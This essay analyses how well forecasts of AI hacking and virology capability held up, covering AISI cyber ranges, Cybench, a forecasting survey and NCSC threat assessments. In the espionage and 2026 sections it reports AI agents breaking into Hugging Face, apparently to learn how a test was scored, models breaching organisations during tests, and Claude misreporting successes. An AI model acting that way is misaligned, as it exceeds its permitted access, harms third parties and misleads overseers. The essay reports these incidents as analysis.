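Time horizons come from separate exercises, but a real intrusion requires many actions in sequence, so AISI also tests models on its cyber ranges. *The Last Ones* simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Cooling Tower* simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges, and finds that performance rose steadily with the computing power used per attempt, with no sign of a plateau.

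Progress can look sudden when an attack has many steps. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has one chance at each of 32 independent steps. If it has a 94% chance of success at each step, it finishes the whole attack about 14% of the time. At 99%, it finishes about 72% of the time. Models can retry failed steps, which improves their chances, but a forecaster who slightly underestimates a model's success rate at each step could still greatly underestimate how often it completes the attack.

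The first version of Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, completed *The Last Ones* but got stuck on *Cooling Tower*. A later version completed *The Last Ones* in 6 of 10 attempts and *Cooling Tower* in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed *The Last Ones* in 3 of 10. AISI points out that Mythos Preview improved without a new model release. Forecasts based on counting releases would miss this kind of improvement. The success rates are imprecise because each comes from only ten attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

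These attempts had budgets of up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap in the time-horizon tests. No model finished *The Last Ones* with fewer than 30 million. AISI does not convert the results into time horizons because it tested only two ranges, and success on a single 20-hour task does not establish a 20-hour time horizon.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has stronger security controls than the earlier ranges, and AISI chose not to plant a route through it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it.

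*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 is a much firmer result than the spring's 3 out of 10, though it is still compatible with a true success rate of about 75%.

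Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range, but GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, did. Cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that AISI had been raising its forecasts all year and that progress still exceeded them. That is a stronger sign of persistent underestimation than one missed prediction, particularly since AISI didn't publish a probability for the prediction. The miss is only mildly surprising if AISI thought a solution in 2026 was 30% likely, but if it thought 3%, something was badly wrong with its forecast.

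The test was also easier than AISI intended, because a setup error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though not login details. AISI's prediction presumably concerned the range as designed, and nobody knows yet whether the models would have solved that version. The error can't fully explain the successes, since GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access and failed.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is fair in that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide might all improve the results, but it would be misleading about attacks on real companies, because the test conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security reports that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some of the built-in Windows protection, and that the network was small, with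 automated defences but no person or AI responding to alarms. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, also cautioned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

Results from another tester suggest that evasion is improving more slowly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual challenges. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, up from 51%. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, though it judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

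The same two models scored six points apart on Irregular's network challenges, but on Zero Energy the older model always failed and the newer one always succeeded. A forecast made in 2025 would probably have been close on the network challenges and almost certainly far off on Zero Energy. AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from starting positions both outside and inside the network, which should show how much of December's result depended on the setup error.

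## Two forecasts of one hacking benchmark, Cybench

Cybench is a clearer case than Zero Energy because the forecasters published numbers. It is a public set of 40 hacking tasks. Around the start of 2025, two groups forecast the best score AI would reach on it by about the end of that year. One group used a statistical model and forecast 66%. The other surveyed 421 people, whose median forecast was 62%. The best score was 82%.

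The tasks come from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams look for weaknesses in deliberately flawed software and prove they have broken in by recovering a hidden string of text. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives the fastest professional team's time for each task, which ranges from 2 minutes to nearly 25 hours. At least one team solved each task, so a perfect score is possible.

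### From release date to score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published the statistical forecast in February 2025, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Few models had Cybench scores at the time, so a trend line through those scores alone would have rested on very little data. As an intermediate step, the researchers used a general rating that nearly every leading model had. It comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Under the standard Elo formula, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons.

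The first step fits a straight line to the ratings of the models that were the best of their time:

Elo = c·t + d

where t is the release date, c is the number of points gained per unit of time, and d is the line's starting height. The second step converts a rating to a benchmark score with the same S-shaped function σ that Ho and colleagues use:

score = σ(e·Elo + f)

Here e and f are constants fitted to the benchmark. This step uses all the tested models, including weaker ones, and assumes that rating and score are related in the same way for all of them. If we substitute the first equation into the second, the log odds of success, log(score/(1 − score)), rise by the same amount every month, so percentage scores climb fastest around 50%.

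The researchers made two versions of the forecast. For the low-elicitation version, they ran 17 models themselves with simple software that gave each model two command shells, a file editor, and a limit of 50 messages and two million tokens. The high-elicitation version added the best publicly reported results, which other teams had often obtained with far more elaborate software. The difference can be large. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple setup and 62.2% in the best public one.

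### The backtest and the result

Before forecasting, Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods on 38 models and six older benchmarks. They split the models into four groups by release date, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. Predicting scores through Elo had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for the leading models, compared with 12.5 for predicting them directly from release date. Predicting them through a summary of each model's scores on other benchmarks had a slightly lower error, 8.2 points, but those scores were often missing for the newest models.

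This support is limited because some of the test periods were only two months long, as the researchers acknowledge, while their forecast looked almost a year ahead. The older benchmarks were also mostly sets of questions, whereas Cybench requires a model to work through a task with tools.

For January 2026, the model predicted a Cybench score of 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high elicitation. With high elicitation, it predicted that the score would reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. The paper warned that these forecasts might be "too conservative" because the method did not account for reasoning models, which had only just appeared.

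The 82% came from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025. Anthropic tested it on 39 of the 40 tasks and reported the average success rate for a single attempt. Interpolating between the forecasting model's 66% for January and 90% for December 2026 puts 82% at around July 2026, seven or eight months later than it actually happened.

The forecast had been fairly accurate until November. On the same curve, the expected score for the end of September 2025 was about 55%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that month, scored 60%. If Anthropic had held Opus 4.5 back until mid-January, and no other developer had done better, the survey's 62% would have looked almost perfect and the model's 66% a little high. As with Google's Minerva in 2022, one release shortly before the deadline made the miss much larger.

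However, the next release suggests that the miss was more than an accident of timing. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's test report for Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores on a smaller set of 35 Cybench tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 89% on it, and Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, scored 100%. The smaller set was evidently easier. If Opus 4.6 had failed all five missing tasks, it would have scored 87.5% on the full benchmark, and solving just one of them would have brought it to 90%. Opus 4.5 seems to have solved about one of the four that Anthropic had tested earlier and then dropped, so Opus 4.6 probably reached 90%, or came very close, before the forecast's 95% interval began.

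### Why the warning was right for one benchmark and wrong for another

The same model, with the same warning, forecast a score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified with high elicitation. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. Raising every high-elicitation forecast because of this warning would have made the Cybench forecast more accurate but the SWE-bench Verified forecast less accurate.

Even in advance, the two benchmarks differed in how much high elicitation raised the forecast, by 33 points for SWE-bench but only 11 for Cybench. The researchers thought this was probably because few people had yet tried hard to get good Cybench results. The "high" Cybench forecast therefore described a future in which people still weren't trying very hard. Many teams had already been competing on a public leaderboard for SWE-bench, so much of the easy improvement was already in the data.

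Developers also began to train for hacking skill directly. According to Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Claude's earlier gains in hacking were by-products of making it a better general assistant, but for Sonnet 4.5 the company assigned researchers to improve its ability to find and repair flaws in code. Sonnet 4.5 then did better on Cybench with one attempt per task than the company's previous flagship, released only two months earlier, did with ten. A forecast based on a general rating cannot anticipate this, because it assumes that a given rating always corresponds to the same hacking score. The published scores don't show how much of the later jump to 82% came from such training and how much came from general progress in reasoning.

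Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. With ten attempts per task, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of a 37-task version of the benchmark. The survey's 62% was therefore either two points too high or more than 14 points too low for the same model, depending on how attempts are counted. Binksmith and colleagues count only first attempts on SWE-bench, because a working programmer doesn't have the hidden tests that identify the best attempt. That reasoning is less persuasive for hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't. Anthropic makes a similar argument for running each task many times.

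### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, ran the survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. It recruited respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter, and they were not representative of the public. Epoch AI reports that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and that three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less.

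Survey respondents forecast the best score on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which changed some of the starting scores. The table adds forecasts from Pimpale and colleagues where available, with high elicitation except for RE-Bench.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Survey median | Statistical model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
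| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 = expert reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | – | 40.7% |

The medians were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on OSWorld and Cybench, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks because the median combines two groups. People who answered before the o3 announcement had a median that o3 had already passed by the end of 2024, and people who answered afterwards went somewhat too high. The OSWorld result is hard to interpret because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

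Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave and suggests two reasons for the Cybench miss. Many respondents argued generally from the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the existing trend. Many also expected AI companies to withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. This second reason has little to do with capability, since a respondent who expected models to be capable of 80% could reasonably have answered 62% if they doubted that any company would publish the higher score.

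Neither reason can be the whole explanation, because the statistical model extended the trend and did not include companies' motives, yet its forecast was still 16 points too low. It also overshot on SWE-bench Verified by almost as much as the survey did. Because the survey and the model made such similar errors on both benchmarks, habitual timidity among human forecasters is not a very convincing explanation. More likely, the evidence available in early 2025 pointed too low for hacking and too high for software.

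The survey's own materials were part of that evidence. They gave the best Cybench score as 35%, but the US government's AI safety institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%, which the organisers did not know. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Added to the correct 45%, that gives 72%, so the outdated figure may account for about half of the miss. On SWE-bench Verified, the starting figure was too high. OpenAI's 71.7% for o3 was the best of five attempts, but the survey's rules counted only first attempts, on which the record at the end of 2024 was 62%. Some respondents explicitly reasoned from 72% that the benchmark would soon be nearly solved. Their forecast of 88% was ambitious in any case, since all the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems. Eli Lifland's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* describes a similar error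 in the AI 2027 scenario, which predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was actually 74.5%.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 70% of these ranges on Cybench and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, much better than the record of the 2021 contest. These figures don't establish how well calibrated the respondents were, because all the ranges for a given benchmark are checked against one outcome. If the Cybench score had been ten points lower, most of the ranges that missed it might have contained it.

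Survey respondents who expected faster AI progress in general were not reliably more accurate. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland reports that his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects rapid progress, did particularly well on Cybench. Their worst results relative to other respondents were on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra, who came third overall, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Across all respondents, Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between those who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later.

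### Revenue and public concern

The survey's largest underestimate was of the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the actual figure, the lowest share for any question.

An outdated starting figure also contributed here. The survey gave $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, which is still well short because revenue grew almost fivefold.

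Respondents underestimated commercial growth but, in the same weeks, overestimated public alarm about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Raising all their forecasts to correct for caution would have improved the one on commercial growth and worsened the one on public alarm.

### OpenAI's risk levels

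The remaining questions were about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its system for rating how dangerous its models could be. In the version then in force, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas, before accounting for safeguards. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium during 2025, and a 30% chance that the rating that covers biological threats would rise from medium to high. Both ratings rose, as did the rating for model autonomy, which respondents had given a 65% chance of rising. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from the framework in April, so the 40% forecast for it could not be scored.

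The biological rating may have risen partly as a precaution. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent among the models that companies "proactively" released with stronger safeguards. Under the framework, a high rating called for safeguards, so an unsure developer had a reason to assign the rating early.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model will gain the capability within the year, in which case the company certainly raises the rating. Suppose also that if the model does not gain it, there is still a 40% chance that the company will be unable to rule it out and will raise the rating anyway. Then

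P(rating rises) = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58

A forecaster who judged the capability perfectly but forgot that the rating can also rise as a precaution would answer 30% when the right answer was 58%. If the rating did rise, the chance that the model really had the capability would increase from 30% to about 52% (0.30/0.58).

Companies also have reasons to delay raising a rating, because safeguards are costly and a high rating attracts attention. If OpenAI had delayed, a forecast of 30% could have looked too high even though the model was already capable. An outsider can't tell which of these distortions is larger without knowing how much certainty a company requires before it acts.

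The rating scale also changed when OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025 and redefined the biological category. In May, Binksmith and colleagues said they would have to record that question as ambiguous. Epoch AI later recorded it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the original standard of meaningfully helping people with basic training to create a threat. Whether 30% was an underestimate therefore depends partly on a judgement about how the old scale maps onto the new one. OpenAI had given some warning before the rating rose. In early 2025, when it released Deep Research, a tool that searches and analyses many sources, it described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices such help.

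The cybersecurity rise is somewhat better evidence, because a medium rating did not trigger the safeguards that a high one did, so OpenAI had less reason to assign it early. The rating is still a very coarse measure, and a forecaster could have predicted it correctly while being badly wrong about how much scores would improve. On OpenAI's own set of professional-level hacking tasks, o1 had scored 23%, while Deep Research, the system that reached medium, scored 70%.

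### The 2026 survey

The organisers ran the survey again, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion, and closed it on 25 January 2026. Its forecasts cover the whole year, so there are no final results yet. The nearest thing to an early result is Cotra's own predictions from the same month. She soon thought her time-horizon forecast was too low. She also at first thought AI had disproved her prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but she writes in Planned Obsolescence that this case was "more ambiguous" than she had assumed. However, Cotra is one forecaster, and her benchmark forecasts in the previous round were mostly too high.

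## The UK National Cyber Security Centre's two-year threat assessments

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the spy agency GCHQ, forecasts whether real attacks will get worse, which is what security officials most want to know. Benchmark scores and company ratings give only indirect evidence of this. In January 2024 and May 2025, the NCSC published assessments of AI's effect on hacking, each looking roughly two years ahead. Its analysts use classified intelligence as well as public sources, so outsiders have to judge the forecasts with less information than the analysts had.

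### The probability scale

The NCSC takes its terms from a yardstick that UK intelligence analysts share, in which each expression stands for a range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

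On this scale, "unlikely" means about a 30% chance, though in conversation people often use the word for things they don't expect to have to deal with.

### The assessment of January 2024

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* includes a table of how much AI would help different attackers over the following two years. In the table, reconnaissance means researching a target, and social engineering means manipulating people into giving away information or access. Lateral movement means spreading from one computer to others inside a network, and exfiltration means copying data out.

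| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift (from a low base) |
| Tools (malware, exploits) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift (from a low base) |
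| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

In the NCSC's ratings, "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift". The NCSC attached no measurements to the ratings, and its text is not always consistent with them. It wrote that any near-term uplift in malware and exploits would "highly likely" go only to attackers who were already capable, but its table shows a moderate uplift for novices in the same area, a higher rating than for organised criminals. Evidence that novices had improved would therefore support the table and count against the text, unless "near-term" meant much less than two years.

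The NCSC also judged more advanced uses of AI "unlikely to be realised before 2025". It published the assessment on 24 January 2024, so this judgement covered only about eleven months of the two-year forecast period.

All of these judgements assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI". A forecast with such a condition is lower than the overall probability if a breakthrough would make the event more likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that advanced uses had a 30% chance without a breakthrough and an 80% chance with one, and that a breakthrough had a 10% chance. Then

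P(advanced uses) = 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.35

The assessment assumed there would be no breakthrough in transformative AI, and that assumption probably held. The NCSC defined transformative AI as a system with a transformative impact on society, such as artificial general intelligence. The reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 sped up progress in hacking, but they were not a breakthrough on that scale. Any errors in the assessment are therefore probably not due to the assumption failing.

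Here is how the main judgements have fared:

| Judgement in January 2024 | Stated likelihood | Public evidence since |
|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Serious attacks increased, but AI's share is unknown |
| The threat to 2025 will come from better versions of existing methods | None given | Correct |
| Advanced uses will appear before 2025 | Unlikely | No clear public case, so probably a good forecast |
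| AI will make it harder to fix known flaws before attackers use them | Highly likely | The time available shrank to days, but AI's share is unknown |
| Criminals' use of AI will contribute to ransomware | Likely | Plausible, but nobody has published a measurement |

City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure* reports that "nationally significant" attacks more than doubled in the year to May 2025. This fits the forecast of more attacks, but many things besides AI could have caused the increase. The NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, from late 2024, describes criminals as using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. Its wording is almost the same as that of the January forecast, so it is poor evidence that the forecast came true.

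### The assessment of May 2025

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* drops the earlier assumption of no breakthrough and warns instead that "technical surprise is likely". Five of its six key judgements contain the words "almost certainly", but they mostly predict only the direction of change and are very unlikely to be wrong, such as the judgement that AI will continue to make parts of an intrusion more effective.

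The NCSC's most useful judgement for testing forecasts is that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was unlikely in the period to 2027, meaning a 25–35% chance. It expected skilled attackers to automate parts of an attack while remaining in the loop themselves. The wording is a little inconsistent, because the NCSC then states, without giving a probability, that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop". A reader who remembered only that sentence would miss the 25–35% chance of full automation.

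The UK NCSC also expected the most important development to be AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws, and this looks right. New Zealand NCSC's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. A UK government project that used frontier AI to search official code found hundreds of potential problems in its pilot, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

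### An espionage campaign and unplanned break-ins

Six months after the May assessment, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people intervening at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. Claude's output also sometimes described successes that had not happened.

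People were still involved, so this was not the event the NCSC had called unlikely, but it was much closer to it than most readers of the assessment would have expected by November 2025. The figures come only from Anthropic, and a share of the work is hard to interpret when a few human decisions may matter more than thousands of routine steps.

The campaign is clearer evidence against the January 2024 table. Claude did much of the work inside the victims' networks, where the NCSC had expected minimal uplift even for the most capable states. Saving labour lets a group attack more targets, and the NCSC counted gains in efficiency as a benefit to attackers, so Claude's work would count as uplift even if the group had the skill to do it without AI.

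The case also undermines one of the NCSC's reasons for expecting slow progress. Both assessments assumed that a shortage of good training data would restrict the most sophisticated uses, but the group in Anthropic's report used a commercial model and did not have to train its own.

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations without being told to. In July, agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's independent investigation (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

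The July attack on Hugging Face is the best candidate so far for the event that the NCSC called unlikely. AI agents broke into a real company without a person directing them. However, they were running inside a leading AI company, with its models and computing power, and no hostile group had sent them. The NCSC made its judgement in a passage about skilled attackers, so it may have meant attacks that such people could launch and then leave to run unattended. If so, the July attack was not an example, though it shows that the technology is nearly or already good enough for one.

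### The NCSC's post of 1 December 2026

The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) after AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range. Its author, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. This weakens the common objection that models succeed only because test networks are undefended, although no security team was monitoring this one.

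Haigh advised organisations to find and deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". In May 2025 the NCSC had estimated that attackers took days to exploit a flaw after its disclosure, and it expected AI to shorten that time further.

The security consultant Ashley Adkins reports in fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* that the NCSC now considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The advice concerns companies' own analyses, but it seems to apply to the NCSC's assessment of May 2025 as well.

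### Whether the 2025 forecast was too low

The forecast period has not ended. "To 2027" could mean until the start of 2027, which is weeks away, or until the end of that year. An attack that settles the question could still occur, or investigators could find that one already has.

The NCSC also did not define "advanced". The assessment's glossary explains artificial intelligence and software vulnerabilities, but not how to tell an advanced attack from an ordinary one. The Hugging Face attack qualifies as a fully automated advanced attack if "advanced" means breaking into a well-known technology company, but no public example qualifies if it means getting past a skilled security team.

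Even if the event has happened, that alone would not show that the forecast was too low. In each of its two assessments, the NCSC called one advanced use of AI unlikely. If each use had a 30% chance of happening and the two were independent, there would be a 42% chance that exactly one happened (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

The timing would be more of a surprise. Suppose the NCSC's analysts meant a 30% chance by the end of 2027, and thought the event equally likely to occur in any of the 32 months if it had not occurred already. The Hugging Face attack came about 14 months in, and the chance of the event by then was

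1 − 0.7^(14/32) ≈ 14%

If the period ends with 2026, the figure is about 22%. Both figures are probably too high, because models were improving and most of the risk should have come in the later months. So if the attack counts, it is moderate evidence that 30% was too low. I would give the yardstick less weight than the unqualified claim that skilled people would need to remain in the loop, which now looks too strong.

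### What the NCSC and its partners expect now

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a joint warning titled *The AI shift in cyber risk*. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agency heads predict that frontier models will exceed the industry's current expectations and transform both attack and defence, and they write that the timeline "is not years, it is months".

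The agencies' prediction is difficult to score because they did not attach a probability to it or say what would count as a transformation. They were also urging leaders to act, so the warning is partly precautionary. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. If they are right, a two-year assessment needs updating several times within those two years.

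The NCSC has nonetheless continued to make two-year forecasts. In June 2026 it said attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In November it published its annual review and a new assessment that runs to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). In the review, according to Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026), the NCSC thinks it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations.

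On the yardstick, "highly likely" means 80–90%. The new forecast requires much less than full automation, because a ransomware attack can involve AI-powered malware while people run most of it. The estimates of about 30% and about 85% are therefore for different events, and the difference between them doesn't show that the NCSC has raised its estimate.

Accounts of the forecasts also tend to change or omit the probabilities. techUK, a trade association, changed the ransomware forecast from "highly likely" to "likely", a term that means 55–75%. The Straits Times headline *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* omits the probability, as does the headline of the NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), in which the UK is "facing" such attacks.

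The NCSC's writers may not always have the scale in mind either. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the NCSC's annual review, calls AI "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors". On the scale, "unlikely" means there is about a 30% chance that AI will fundamentally change those goals, which is probably not what the writers meant.

### Attacks have changed less than capability

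The NCSC's annual review covers the year to 31 August 2026. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks that year and helped with 337 of them, 80 of which it rated as nationally significant. Its previous review counted 204 nationally significant incidents out of 429. Unless the NCSC changed how it classifies incidents, the number of serious attacks fell by more than half in a year when AI models became much better at hacking, going from failing AISI's network simulations to completing them.

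Attackers also used familiar methods. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attackers exploiting public-facing applications or remote-access services, misusing valid accounts, or sending phishing messages. The NCSC saw attackers use AI, but this didn't enable any new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*. The NCSC had expected this in both assessments. In May 2025 it said AI was highly likely to improve existing methods instead of creating new ones.

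AI may have made a substantial difference even if attackers still use familiar methods. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, argues that AI lets attackers find old weaknesses on a far greater scale. If he is right, even a huge AI-driven wave of attacks would mostly use the same four routes, so the number of attacks is a better guide to AI's effect than the methods. In November, Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in the coming months.

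That rise may have begun. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Without the numbers, outsiders can't tell whether monthly reports rose from two to fifteen or from 200 to 1,500. Victims may also have become more likely to suspect AI after a month of official warnings.

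Even in well-known attacks, AI's role can be hard to establish. ITPro calls a November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions "AI-fuelled", but Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reported on 30 November that the ministry and the NCSC were still trying to establish the cause. Switzerland's NCSC considers the scale of autonomous AI attacks unclear. Forecasts of AI-powered attacks will be much harder to check than forecasts of test scores until investigators can routinely identify AI's part in an attack.

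## Forecasts of when AI would match expert virologists on a test

Around the start of 2025, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists on a written test. Most expected it after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025. Most were therefore wrong by more than five years, compared with about three years for the MATH forecasters of 2021. Unlike the MATH error, this one arose partly because available models were already much better at the test than almost anyone realised.

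### How SecureBio built the test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each describes an experiment, often with an image, and the correct answer explains what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, developed it with the Center for AI Safety to measure the practical knowledge that researchers pick up from colleagues and can't easily find in textbooks.

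SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the organisation recruited virologists with an average of almost six years' research experience, and that 68 of them wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts then reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, and left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of material it considered too hazardous. The remaining questions cover methods that researchers routinely use for legitimate purposes, though some of those methods could also help someone do harm.

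Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, even with internet access, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each of them had answered.

The test is marked strictly, which may explain why specialists scored only 22.1% in their own field. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes the recommended format for a later version of the test. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every correct statement and no incorrect one. Someone who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a seven-statement question completely right only about 21% of the time (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21). At 89% per statement, the figure is 44%. These calculations treat the statements as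 independent, which they probably aren't, but a fairly small advantage on each statement could explain why o3 scored twice as high as the virologists.

SecureBio has another explanation, compatible with this one. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual virologists matched that consensus less often than SecureBio had expected. A language model has learned from papers, forums and patents across the whole field, so it may be good at predicting what several specialists would agree on.

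The result did not hold for every laboratory test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, where experts averaged 79%. On the harder BioLP-bench, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34% and experts averaged 38%. Depending on the test, a forecast that AI would match experts at solving laboratory problems may or may not have come true by April 2025.

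### What the forecasters expected

The forecasts come from a study summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Of the 46 experts, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest had expertise in one of the two. The group included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks.

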